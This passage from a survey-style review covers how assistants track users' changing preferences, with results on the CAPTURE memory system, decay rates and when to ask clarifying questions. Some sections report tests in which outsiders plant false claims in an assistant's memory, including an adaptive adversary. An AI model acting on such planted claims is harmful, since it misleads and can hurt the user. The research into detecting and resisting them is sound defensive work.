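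In this case, the assistant may have to decide before the next message to the daughter goes out, whereas a detector that watches a regular log can wait for more evenings of data.

### Four clues and how they fail

The best clue to *scope* is an explicit statement from the speaker, such as "She can see everything while Maria is here". But people often leave out conditions that are obvious to them, so the assistant has to guess them. If the woman had a cold that evening and it was a Tuesday, the exception might cover nurses, colds or Tuesdays. *PairPref* (2026) tests this kind of judgement by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation.

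Words such as "tonight" and "usually" can indicate how long a preference will last. In *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, a user ordering snacks says "only sixty dollars tonight" and "keep forty as my usual limit". The assistant applies the sixty-dollar limit to that order and saves the forty-dollar limit in the user's profile for later sessions. Without such words, duration is hard to judge. Under the rules of *DyadMem* (2026), a test of assistants' long-term memory, the word "like", the present tense, a single repetition or a single purchase never proves a stable preference by itself.

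Sarcasm often uses the same words that would mark a lasting preference, as in "Oh yes, always tell her everything." *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, explains that sarcasm is hard to detect in writing because it depends heavily on context and varies between cultures, and because writing lacks tone of voice and facial expression. The best clue here is that the assistant had already asked twice that week, so a detector would need the earlier conversation. The system in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) has a component for context, but its developers tested it only on single sentences.

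Another clue to duration is which statement came last. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice system in which the user's current statement always overrides an older memory. That is reasonable for tonight's request, but the latest statement may also be a joke or an exception. Language models can also confuse a recent mention with a recent change. In a test from *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from one preference to another and later mentions the old one as something in the past. When that mention was moved closer to the final question, a Qwen model gave the old preference as the answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it.

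A repeated preference is better evidence of a lasting change than a single remark. *SAGER* (2026), a recommendation system, instructs its language model to use one new choice to refine a long-term preference, not replace it. But temporary preferences can also repeat. A person might express the same one every evening for a week because a nurse is staying with them. And someone who has made up her mind may say so once and expect that to be enough, so an assistant that waits for repetition will be slow to act on her decision.

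The source of a sentence seems to be the most reliable clue, but giving her own messages more weight than documents can still mislead the assistant. She may paste a paragraph from her son's email into her message, or she may tell the nurse about a real change, which the assistant then first sees in the nurse's notes.

### A limit on rules that use only timing and source

The easiest clues to obtain are timing (how long ago something last confirmed the old belief) and source (which channel the new claim came through), because a program can read both from a log without understanding the sentence. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that uses only these two clues.

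Such a rule can accept a false claim (one inserted by someone else) or reject a genuine one. How often it must make these errors depends on the *total variation distance* between the two kinds of claim. This is the largest difference, over all sets of possible observations, between a set's probability when claims are false and its probability when they are genuine. The distance is 0 if false and genuine claims have identical patterns of timing and source, and 1 if the patterns never overlap.

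Let *A* be all the combinations of timing and source for which the rule accepts a claim. The two error rates then add up to

P(*A* | false) + 1 − P(*A* | genuine) ≥ 1 − distance,

because P(*A* | genuine) can't exceed P(*A* | false) by more than the distance.

If the distance is 0.4, the error rates sum to at least 0.6, however the rule is adjusted. A rule that rejects only 10% of genuine changes must therefore accept at least 50% of false claims. Somebody who deliberately writes false claims can make them resemble genuine ones, which reduces the distance and raises this minimum.

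Hossain and colleagues estimated the distance from 480 matched pairs of simulated histories, one with a genuine change and one with a false claim. It was about 0.34, so the error rates of any such rule should sum to at least about 0.66. A filter that accepted changes only from the user's own channel accepted 21% of the false claims and rejected 46% of the genuine ones. Its error rates therefore summed to 0.67, close to the estimated minimum. A separate program that used the whole history was right 83.5% of the time on pairs it had not seen, so its error rates summed to about 0.33.

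The nurse's visit is an extreme case because it produces the same sharing log as a change of mind. The distance is therefore 0, and no rule that uses only the log can tell the two apart better than a coin toss.

The inequality holds for any two kinds of claim, but Hossain and colleagues measured the distance only between claims grouped by who wrote them. They count a preference the user really has for one evening as genuine, and they exclude sarcasm from this part of the analysis. So their estimate of 0.34 doesn't show how hard it is to tell lasting preferences from temporary ones. The limit also doesn't apply to rules that use other clues, such as wording.

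### Six possible responses

CAPTURE also uses the history. A small language model reads each message, document or tool result and records any claim about the user, how widely and for how long the claim is meant to apply, the model's confidence and the claim's source. About seven in ten of these items contain no preference, so the model can also record nothing. A second component, the *gate*, compares the claim with the system's current estimates and assigns a probability to each of six responses. The examples below apply these responses to the flat.

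| Response | What the assistant does | When this would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Leaves the March instruction as it is | She was being sarcastic |
| Add | Stores a new belief beside the old ones | She has said something about her son, on whom it had no instruction |
| Narrow | Limits the March instruction to evenings without a nurse | She meant only the nurse's stay |
| Revise | Replaces the March instruction | She has changed her mind |
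| Hold back | Stores the claim but doesn't act on it | The sentence came from an email and she may or may not agree |
| Ask | Puts a question to her | Several of these are plausible |

If an assistant's memory records the scope of each instruction, the assistant can narrow the old instruction and keep the new sentence too. Without scopes, it can only ignore the new sentence or delete the old instruction.

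In the simulated tests, some users had two valid preferences, each for a different setting. When these users switched settings, CAPTURE narrowed the old belief 71% of the time. StateMem, a comparison system that replaces an old claim whenever a new one contradicts it, did the equivalent 4% of the time.

Narrowing and revising can each be the wrong choice. If the woman has changed her mind for good and the assistant only narrows the instruction, it will go back to withholding information when the nurse leaves. If she meant only the nurse's stay and the assistant revises, it will go on telling her daughter everything. The second mistake is harder to undo, because she can pass on withheld information later but can't take back what her daughter has read. That is a reason to narrow when in doubt, except where silence could be dangerous, for example after a fall. CAPTURE made the two mistakes at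 similar rates, revising in 9% of cases where narrowing was right and narrowing in 10% of cases where revising was right.

An assistant that adds an exception whenever a person departs from its rule will eventually have a rule made up mostly of exceptions. Suppose the woman shares her record when the nurse is there, then when she has a cold, then at weekends. The assistant could store three exceptions, but a change of mind would explain all three. To tell which is right, it needs to see whether she shares her record on a weekday evening when she is well and the nurse is away.

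People don't always agree on the right response either. Three annotators who had not worked on the test labelled 720 of its events. Their agreement was 0.78 on whether a claim was genuine but 0.67 on which of the six responses was right, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Three rates of forgetting

CAPTURE stores beliefs in three layers. The *stable* layer holds lasting values and facts about the user, the *contextual* layer holds preferences tied to one setting or project, and the *transient* layer holds immediate goals. If nothing confirms a belief for *t* days, the system multiplies its confidence in that belief by e^(−γ*t*), where γ is the layer's daily decay rate. Suppose the woman talks to the assistant all afternoon and then says nothing for nine days.

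| Layer | Example in the flat | Daily decay rate | Confidence left after nine days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | She likes to keep her health to herself | 0.01 | 91% |
| Contextual | Her daughter may see everything while a nurse is staying | 0.1 | 41% |
| Transient | She wants tonight's record sent early | 0.5 | 1% |

The percentages show the effect of time alone. The full score also depends on the system's initial confidence and a learned factor. After the silence, the assistant has almost forgotten the early sending but keeps most of its confidence that she is generally reserved. If she then says something that contradicts this, the assistant can compare her statement with a firm belief.

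The layers also differ in how much evidence they need. CAPTURE overwrites a stable belief only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session. This prevents a single misread joke from overwriting the belief, but it also delays the update when the user announces a real change of mind only once. A claim the system holds back fades at a rate of 0.135 a day, and the system drops it after 14 days if nothing supports it.

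In the middle layer, elapsed time is a poor substitute for context. A belief about what the woman wants during a nurse's visit doesn't become less accurate while no nurse is there. But if the nurse returns after three months, CAPTURE's confidence in the belief will have fallen to e^(−9), or about 0.01%. CAPTURE might still find the belief, because confidence makes up only a fifth of the score it uses to search its memory.

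The stable layer also loses confidence quickly compared with how slowly most people's values change. After a year without confirmation, 2.6% of the confidence is left. Hossain and colleagues chose the rates by trying several on simulated histories of 12 to 20 events, with gaps of at most 14 days, so the rates may not suit someone who uses an assistant for years. Fixed rates worked better than learned ones. When the system learned the rates, all three drifted towards 0.08, and the share of genuine changes it followed was 3.1 percentage points lower.

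### When CAPTURE asks

CAPTURE asks the user when the gate's probabilities are too spread out. It measures the spread by *entropy*, the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the six responses, which is 0 when one response is certain and 1.79 when all six are equally likely. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold at 1.24 so that CAPTURE would ask at most once in twelve interactions.

Suppose the gate gives 70% to narrowing and 10% each to revising, holding back and keeping. The entropy is 0.94, so the assistant narrows without asking. If the gate instead gives 40% to revising, 30% to narrowing, 20% to holding back and 10% to keeping, the entropy is 1.28, so the assistant asks.

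The rule's weakness is that the assistant never asks unless at least four responses are possible. If the gate gives 50% to keeping and 50% to revising, the entropy is only 0.69, so the assistant acts without asking, even though it has no idea which of these opposite responses is right. Three equally likely responses reach only 1.10, which is also too low for it to ask.

Another part of the theorem suggests a better rule. In a simpler setting with only two possible answers, it is best to ask whenever the chance of guessing wrong exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance of a misleading answer. By that rule, the assistant should ask when the two answers seem equally likely, unless the penalty for asking is very large.

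In the tests, CAPTURE asked questions slightly less often than its limit allowed. According to the labels, 79% of its questions were appropriate, and it asked in 70% of the cases that called for a question.

### Results

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated histories, or *episodes*, from 96 users who didn't appear in its training data. Some users kept the same preferences, some changed them, and some made sarcastic remarks, typing errors or vague comments. In other episodes, someone else made false claims or the user's wishes conflicted with a safety rule.

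The first column of figures shows how often a language-model judge preferred a system's replies to those of the same model without personalisation. The other columns show how often the system followed a genuine change, how often a harmless remark wrongly changed its memory, and how often a false claim affected a reply.

| System | Preferred replies | Genuine changes followed | Memory changed by harmless remarks | Replies affected by false claims |
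|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest evidence first | 63.8% | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| User's own channel only | 61.5% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| StateMem (new claim replaces old) | 66.1% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| Neural network with the same training labels | 69.3% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 71.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

The system that favoured the newest evidence followed the most genuine changes, but it also accepted far more jokes, slips and false claims as genuine. CAPTURE followed nearly as many genuine changes and made far fewer of these errors. Users had only hinted at most of the changes it missed, and real people may often reveal changes in their values through hints.

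The most informative comparison is with the neural network, which learned from the same labelled examples as CAPTURE, could choose among the same six responses and could ask questions roughly as often, but had one flat memory instead of three layers. Its replies beat StateMem's by 3.2 points, compared with 5.4 for CAPTURE's, and it achieved most of CAPTURE's reduction in false claims. So most of the improvement seems to come from training a system to distinguish the cases.

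The layers seem to matter in CAPTURE's design, but another design can do well without them. When Hossain and colleagues removed the layers from CAPTURE, the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 5.4 percentage points, to about 78%. The neural network, which doesn't use these layers, followed 82.1%.

The source filter did slightly better than CAPTURE when a false claim came from an outside document, but much worse when it came from the user's own message. False claims in the user's messages affected 43.6% of replies with the source filter, compared with 17.5% with CAPTURE.

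CAPTURE was also less secure against an adversary who knew in detail how it worked. False claims then affected 24.7% of its replies, more than twice the usual rate. The source filter's rate was 22.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The same program generated all these episodes and CAPTURE's training data, although a different language model wrote the test conversations. Hossain and colleagues therefore also ran CAPTURE, without retraining it, on HorizonBench, the outside test of changing preferences. CAPTURE scored 0.78 for revising beliefs, against 0.79 for the system that favoured the newest evidence. For resolving contradictions, CAPTURE scored 0.72, the neural network 0.68 and the newest-first system 0.58. HorizonBench contains no false claims from outsiders, so much of what CAPTURE is designed to guard against was absent. It also doesn't let a system ask questions.

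For a test with real people, 40 participants used a neutral assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, they judged whether each preference the software had extracted was genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. Hossain and colleagues then replayed the conversations to each system. The judge preferred CAPTURE's replies to the unpersonalised ones 67.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the neural network and 63.0% for StateMem. Participants rated CAPTURE's replies 4.1 out of 5 and StateMem's 3.8.

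This is the best evidence that the method works outside simulations, but it is limited. The participants never talked to CAPTURE, and when it asked a question during the replay, it got a perfect answer from their stored labels. They labelled only what the software had detected, so changes it missed weren't counted as errors. Hossain and colleagues also don't report separately how well CAPTURE told temporary preferences from lasting ones in these conversations, and two or three weeks is too short to tell whether a preference lasts.

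The preprint is also inconsistent in places. For example, it gives CAPTURE's added delay per turn as about 630 milliseconds in one passage and 2,480 in another. Nobody else appears to have repeated the results yet.

### Other ways to store scope and duration

Some recent designs use fixed rules where CAPTURE uses a trained gate. *Jarvis* saves something to a user's profile only if a model is at least 80% sure that the speaker is stating a lasting fact about themselves or asking the assistant to remember it. Each entry has a validity period, and only an explicit correction can replace it. These rules should keep most passing remarks out of the profile, but if the woman's priorities change and she never says so, the old entry stays.

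*Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) sets out rules for when an assistant should save a preference, check it or ask about it. The assistant should save preferences that users explicitly describe as lasting, treat instructions with a stated scope as temporary, and ask when the scope or duration is unclear. If it is still uncertain, it should choose the weaker commitment. Under these rules, an assistant told "My daughter can see everything now" should ask the user to clarify. The original rules did not explicitly cover contradictions or second-hand preferences, which make the son's email difficult, but the researchers later wrote a fuller version that covers both.

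A stricter approach limits what an assistant may conclude from a remark. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026), each stored event belongs to one person and one task. A one-off choice can never become a lasting preference, an explicit preference applies only to its original task, and the assistant may not infer personality traits from either. Under these rules, the assistant in the flat would never turn the March instruction into a general rule about privacy. But if the ban on inferring traits also covered values, the assistant could not estimate her values at all, and would have no basis for deciding what to do in a situation she had never mentioned.

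Ding and colleagues propose a less drastic principle, *scope non-expansion*, under which a stored item's scope must not grow as the system processes it. An assistant could still form a general estimate of her values, but it would have to treat that estimate as a new, uncertain inference that lacks the authority of her original instruction.

CAPTURE interprets a remark when it arrives, so a mistake can affect everything that follows. *HabitusMem* instead keeps the raw history and writes a new set of records for each request, marking each belief as active, superseded or retracted. If the woman's behaviour in November shows that she was joking in October, the next set of records can reflect that. But the program has to reread the history for each request, and a long history may not fit.

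Its developers also tested whether an assistant uses the scope and status in its records. In ten test cases, the records stated that the user had limited a preference to times with their partner, and the user then asked for advice for when they were alone. An assistant built on a Qwen model answered all ten correctly, but one built on a DeepSeek model answered only two correctly.

The Qwen and DeepSeek assistants both did badly when the user had asked them to forget a preference. The records again showed this request in all ten cases, yet Qwen answered only one correctly and DeepSeek two. When a new preference had replaced an old one, each answered nine correctly. Ten cases are too few for precise rates, but they show that an assistant can have a record that correctly shows where a preference applies, or that the user has withdrawn it, and still act on the preference when it shouldn't.

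## When should an agent estimate a person's values again?

After an alarm, an odd remark or a long silence, the assistant in the flat can either keep using its estimate of the woman's priorities or check it. Checking is a form of *re-estimation*, which means gathering new evidence, by observing or asking, to replace or revise a value estimate. McKinlay and colleagues call for regular checks but do not say how often checking is worth the loss of privacy and the attention it takes. They suggest only that research on how norms emerge in groups might help.

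Liscio and colleagues leave open the related question of when an estimate is good enough to use in the first place. They call the missing rule a "satisfaction criterion", and it would depend on how much time and effort people have spent and whether the results have stopped changing. But an agent can't tell from results that had settled by March whether to check again in June.

An agent could check its estimates on a schedule, after a signal that something has changed, or before high-stakes decisions. We can compare these policies using made-up figures.

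### Checking on a schedule

Suppose each check causes the woman 1 unit of trouble, and each evening the assistant uses an outdated estimate causes her 10. The probability that her priorities change on any given day is 0.001, which means they change about once every 2.7 years on average.

If the assistant checks every *T* days, the checks cost 1/*T* a day. A change falls on average halfway between two checks, so the estimate then stays outdated for about *T*/2 evenings. This adds an expected cost of 0.001 × 10 × *T*/2 a day. The total, 1/*T* + 0.005*T*, is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

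*T* = √(2 × 1 / (0.001 × 10)) = √200, or about 14 days.

| Days between checks | Checks a year | Outdated evenings a year | Total cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52 | 1.3 | 65 |
| 14 | 26 | 2.6 | 52 |
| 30 | 12 | 5.5 | 67 |
| 90 | 4 | 16.4 | 168 |

Checking every two weeks is worthwhile only because one outdated evening is as bad as ten checks. The value changes only once every few years, so about 70 of every 71 checks would find nothing. The woman might get tired of the question, and if that made each check five times as burdensome, the best interval would be 32 days.

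Because of the square root, the schedule still works fairly well when the assumed rate of change is somewhat wrong. If her priorities change a quarter as often as the assistant assumes, the best interval is 28 days, and checking every 14 days makes the total loss only 25% higher than the minimum. But if the assumed rate is wrong by a factor of 100, the loss is about five times the minimum.

The calculation also assumes that only a check can end an outdated period, but the woman can reverse a decision at the panel. Suppose she is equally likely to do so on each outdated evening, and the assistant then drops the old estimate. In that case, scheduled checks lower the total cost only if 0.001 × 10 × (the average number of evenings until she reverses a decision)² is more than the cost of a check. With these figures, the average must be more than ten evenings. Scheduled checks are therefore mainly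 useful for mistakes she doesn't notice or can't easily correct.

Schedules also work badly for an assistant that keeps separate estimates for different contexts. With twenty contexts, checking each one every two weeks would mean ten checks a week. It would be more sensible to check the estimate for a nurse's visit only when a nurse is about to come.

### Checking after a signal

A signal can be statistical, such as a CUSUM alarm. With the alarm set at 3, the counter described earlier gives a false alarm about every 135 evenings and detects a rise in sharing from 20% to 80% after 4.5 evenings on average. If the assistant asks one question after each alarm, the total cost is about 20 a year, compared with 52 for the best schedule. But if her sharing rises only to 40%, the delay is 20.6 evenings and the cost is about 78. (That probably overstates the cost, since a smaller change should also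 do less harm per evening.)

An assistant can use a more sensitive alarm if it responds by asking the person a question instead of discarding its estimate. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary question rather than the loss of three months of good evidence.

Signals cannot reveal changes that don't affect what the person does. In an earlier example, the woman's weight on privacy fell from 0.9 to 0.5, but she kept declining to share exactly as before. An assistant could combine the two policies, using the schedule only to catch changes that signals miss. If half of all changes showed up quickly in her choices, the schedule would have to catch only the other half, and the best interval between scheduled estimates would lengthen from 14 to 20 days.

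An event such as a return from hospital can also signal that it is time to estimate a person's values again, even before they have made any new choices. In the survey behind HorizonBench, 17.5% of the new experiences people had planned were followed by large changes in several of their preferences. If the figure were similar for the woman's values, the assistant would usually find no change when it asked after an event, but it would find one far more often than on an ordinary day.

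### Checking before a high-stakes decision

The third policy is to check the estimate when a mistake would have serious consequences. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a general rule: the agent estimates how much better it would do if it heard the answer to a question before acting, and asks the question if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The paper criticises other methods for ignoring how much more is at stake in some tasks than in others.

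In the flat, the probability that the estimate is outdated two weeks after the last check is about 1.4%. If a mistake would cause a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.14, which is less than the loss from asking a question. If a mistake would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss is 1.4 and the assistant should ask. After 90 days without a check, the probability is 8.6%, and the assistant should ask before any single decision where a mistake would cause a loss of more than about 12. As the estimate gets older, a check becomes worthwhile for smaller potential losses.

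This seems the best policy for rare decisions, such as whether to give the record to a doctor who will judge if the woman can go on living alone. However, the assistant must judge how much is at stake for her from its estimate of her values, which may be outdated. If it wrongly estimates that she cares little about independence, it will treat the doctor's request as routine and won't check. Designers could avoid some of this with rules that don't depend on the estimate, such as requiring a check whenever data goes to a new recipient or a decision is hard to undo.

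### When a question is worth its cost

When the assistant doubts its estimate, it has to decide whether to ask the person about tonight's decision. Let *p* be the probability that the estimate is outdated. Suppose that wrongly keeping or wrongly abandoning the estimate carries a loss of 10, and asking a question carries a loss of 1. Keeping the estimate then has an expected loss of 10*p*, and abandoning it has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*). If the person's answer is always right, asking has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9.

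The woman's answer might mislead the assistant, because she misheard the question or answered only for tonight when the assistant meant in general. If 5% of answers mislead, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and asking is worthwhile only when *p* is between 0.15 and 0.85. The 17.5% figure for planned experiences would fall just inside that range. If 10% of answers mislead, the range would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.8, and a planned experience would no longer justify a question.

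The best schedule has a check every 14 days, even though *p* takes about 105 days to reach 0.1 at a rate of 0.001 a day. The checks are more frequent because the schedule calculation includes the loss on every evening until the next check, whereas the calculation that gave 0.1 includes only tonight's loss. An answer about how she ranks privacy and safety is useful for weeks, while one about tonight's nurse is useful only tonight, so the assistant should be readier to ask about her general priorities than about a single decision.

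*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that makes this kind of comparison. A language model generates several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates how the user would answer a possible question under each guess, updates the weights and scores the best action it could take afterwards. It asks only if the expected score, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the score for acting at once.

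In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

REVOIR also did well against methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, two such methods running on GPT-5.4-mini gave nearly as many correct answers but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. An agent can be very uncertain about something that makes no difference to what it should do. In the flat, a weight on privacy of 0.5 and one of 0.9 both mean that the woman wants her record withheld on an ordinary evening, so the agent doesn't need to ask which is right until a decision depends on it. CAPTURE, which asks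 when its probabilities are spread out, doesn't take this into account.

In another version of the test, users could correct wrong answers. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its combined number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for the other methods. This fits the calculation about the panel, where scheduled checks are unnecessary if the user corrects mistakes quickly. Extra reasoning did not replace weighing the burden of asking against the harm of a wrong answer. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer.

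All the users in these tests were simulated, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real people as a next step. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. The hidden preferences stayed the same throughout each task, so the results show how well REVOIR learns preferences that an assistant doesn't yet know. An assistant with an outdated estimate may instead be confident in its answer. If none of REVOIR's guesses includes the possibility that the user has changed, it will calculate that asking has no value.

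The burden a question places on a person also varies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research finding that the timing of interruptions affects how well people do their tasks, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention, so a question about one leaves less for the others. It may be better for an agent to look for the answer elsewhere first, or to do other work while it waits. The home-care assistant could check the nurse's schedule before asking whether she is still staying, and save a question about privacy for breakfast.

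### The inputs nobody has measured

The woman's figures are invented, but researchers also have to choose theirs. In the kitchen test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for a question at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. They set it that low because the methods they were comparing didn't take it into account. For the factual questions, the penalty depended on the number of words. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea of weighing a question's burden to principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. It aims to train assistants to stay within the effort that users choose to spend. That would give the woman a say in the penalty, though she would still have to guess how much future trouble a question might save her.

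Nobody seems to have measured the other inputs for an assistant like this one. The surveys described earlier give correlations over years, which can't be converted into a daily probability that someone's priorities change enough to reverse a decision. There are also no measurements of how much worse it is for a person when the assistant acts on an outdated estimate for an evening than when it asks a question, or of how often people's answers about their own values mislead an assistant at home.

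The closest evidence on misleading answers comes from Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?* They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcohol consumption. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

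When people repeated a comparison, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. If answers misled the assistant that often, asking would be worthwhile for *p* between 0.16 and 0.84 at the 6% rate, but only between 0.3 and 0.7 at the 20% rate. At the 20% rate, taking the majority of three independent answers would cut the error to about 10%, but asking three questions instead of one would raise the total loss from 3 to 4.

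These rates are only a rough guide. The study excluded people who failed attention checks, and an ordinary user may answer more carelessly. But the woman knows her own home much better than most people know kidney allocation. Some people in the study may also have really changed their minds, in which case their new answers weren't misleading. People were least consistent on comparisons they found difficult, where the options seemed nearly equal to them. A wrong decision may matter less to them in such cases, so using the same loss of 10 throughout probably exaggerates the harm.

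The study also suggests that one interval won't suit everyone. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. For the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable, one type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 people for whom both were stable. In a separate analysis, they trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the unstable group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. The increase was smaller for everyone else. An assistant could therefore start with a short interval and lengthen it for a user whose answers keep matching its predictions. But if a user's answers only vary at random, checking more often will mostly record that random variation.

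### What to check

An agent that decides to check its estimates must also choose what to ask about. For example, when Amber's estimated priorities differ from those of her group, the fault may lie in the list of values, the agent's reading of her behaviour or the comparison with the group. If the list omits something that matters to her, she and the other participants may need to extend it. If the agent has misread her, the language model may need to handle a minority language better. If the comparison is at fault, the group's priorities may need an egalitarian rule instead of a utilitarian one.

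Besides asking about her choices, the agent can show Amber the values it found in her arguments. She may simply differ from the group, in which case there is nothing to repair. Liscio and colleagues think the people concerned should keep control, so they don't want agents to make these repairs entirely by themselves.

The assistant in the flat would compare the woman with her own past rather than with a group, and it must also consider that its estimate was right but is now outdated. It should ask her to rank her values again only after it has considered two other explanations. Her daughter may have pressed the button, in which case the assistant has nothing to re-estimate. Or the list of values may have no entry for independence, in which case new weights for privacy and safety will be wrong however carefully the assistant calculates them.

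An agent may also ask the person for a missing fact about the situation. In his thesis, Liscio cites ClarifyDelphi, a system by Pyatkin and co-authors that learned to ask for additional context before judging whether an action is moral. He suggests a similar approach for recognising context shifts, in which people would tell the agent which circumstance had changed their priorities. The agent could then store the link between that circumstance and the change, and use it next time.

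### A question that separates the explanations

*Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues, 2020) tested two ways of resolving an ambiguous estimate. It used the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, neither player gets anything.

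Two hidden numbers determined what each simulated player demanded. The first was how much the player cared about wealth compared with fairness, and the second was how far the player followed these values rather than the norm suggested by other players' responses. The researchers tuned the simulation to 5,950 demands and replies by real people. A second program then observed a player's demands and tried 19,392 combinations of the two numbers to find the best fit.

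After ten rounds, the best combination predicted the demands with a typical error of less than 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. But only 57.4% of cases had a single best combination. In the rest, different priorities fit the same demands equally well.

The program then tried to learn more in two ways. The first was to ask a counterfactual question, such as what the player would demand next if the opponent had rejected an earlier demand instead of accepting it. The program chose the round where changing the opponent's response would put the player in the situation least like those the program had already seen. The second was to play extra rounds, accepting or rejecting demands to create new situations.

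| Evidence | Additional interactions | Cases with a single best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten observed rounds | 0 | 57.4% |
| With counterfactual questions | 1.8 | 83.5% |
| With extra rounds | 8.2 | 86.7% |

The extra rounds resolved slightly more cases in total, but each counterfactual question resolved about four times as many as each extra round. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore recommend counterfactual questions when an agent should disturb people as little as possible.

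This could help with one of the hardest cases in the flat, where a nurse's visit and a change of mind both predict that the woman will share on 80% of evenings. Instead of waiting for the nurse to leave, the assistant could ask, "Would you have sent Tuesday's record if the nurse hadn't been here?" She will probably say no if the nurse is the reason and yes if she has changed her mind.

Real people will answer less reliably than the simulated players, who always knew exactly what they would have done. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it demanding to recall a particular moment and imagine it differently, and the studies of real and hypothetical dilemmas give further reason to doubt their answers. The simulated players also had only two values, which never changed. So the study shows how a well-chosen question can settle what someone values now, but it didn't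 test whether such a question can reveal that their values have changed.

### Does a conflict between words and choices call for a question?

A conflict between what people choose and the reasons they give could also prompt an agent to estimate their values again. In chapter 7 of his thesis, Liscio tested whether such conflicts could guide an agent's questions. He considered five values and used a Dutch survey about energy policy in which participants made choices and explained them.

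A language model labelled the values in each written reason. A program then ranked each participant's values twice, once from their choices and once from the labelled reasons. It selected the people whose two rankings differed most and obtained the correct labels for their reasons. The language model learned from these corrections before the next selection. The experiment used existing labels from human annotators instead of asking the participants.

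The experiment began with labels for 10% of the participants and added another 5% at each step. Liscio compared his method with choosing participants at random and with choosing the reasons for which the language model's predictions were least certain. All three improved the model at about the same speed, with no significant difference between them. With roughly 30% of the reasons labelled, each came close to the performance of a model trained on all of them.

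One likely explanation is that people's words and choices often conflicted in this survey. Liscio measured the gap between a person's two rankings by adding 2 for each pair of values in opposite order and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. With five values, the gap ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 20 for opposite ones. Even with the correct human labels, the average gap was 8.0, equivalent to four of the ten pairs being in opposite order. A large gap was therefore weak evidence that the language model had made a mistake.

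The method also tended to pick people who had written little. If someone's reasons mention no values, all the values tie in the ranking based on those reasons. The gap between that ranking and one without ties is 10, which is above average even though the person has contradicted nothing. The corrections for such people also gave the model few new examples to learn from.

An assistant that asked the woman to explain herself whenever her words and choices disagreed would probably ask too often, and about gaps that had always been there. It would do better to learn how much her words and choices usually differ, and ask when the gap becomes unusually large. Liscio's experiment doesn't test this approach, because the survey recorded each person only once.

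### What to do until the answer comes

The woman may be asleep when the assistant has to decide, or she may ignore the question. Until she answers, the assistant can keep its estimate but treat it as less certain. For example, if she has shared on 18 of 90 evenings, it estimates her sharing rate at 20%. After an alarm, it could keep that figure but give it the weight of only ten evenings, as if she had shared on two of them. If she then shares on four of the next five evenings, the estimate rises to 40%, compared with 23% at full weight. If the alarm was false, a few ordinary evenings will bring the estimate back down, and the assistant can restore the original weight once she confirms that nothing has changed.

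When the assistant is less certain what she wants, it should also act differently. Instead of sending her family the full record or nothing, it could send one line saying that she was up and about today. In this example, sending that line does her 3 units of harm if she still wants privacy and 2 if she now wants her family to know everything, while choosing wrongly between the other two options does her 10.

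| Probability that the old estimate is outdated | Expected cost of sending nothing | Expected cost of one line | Expected cost of the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The single line is never exactly what she wants, but it is the best of the three options when the probability is between about 27% and 78%. An assistant that acted only on its most likely estimate would never choose it. A good compromise also makes asking her less useful. If her loss from the line were less than 1 in both cases, the assistant could send it whenever it was in doubt, without asking her.

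Reversible actions have a similar advantage, because a later answer can still correct them. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's guideline on clarifying questions, under which models should weigh the user's time against the consequences of a wrong assumption. The guideline warns about actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment or a message sent to the wrong person. When a mistake would matter little, the model may state its assumption and let the user correct it. The panel could do the same by showing "Keeping today's record private, as usual" with a button to change it.

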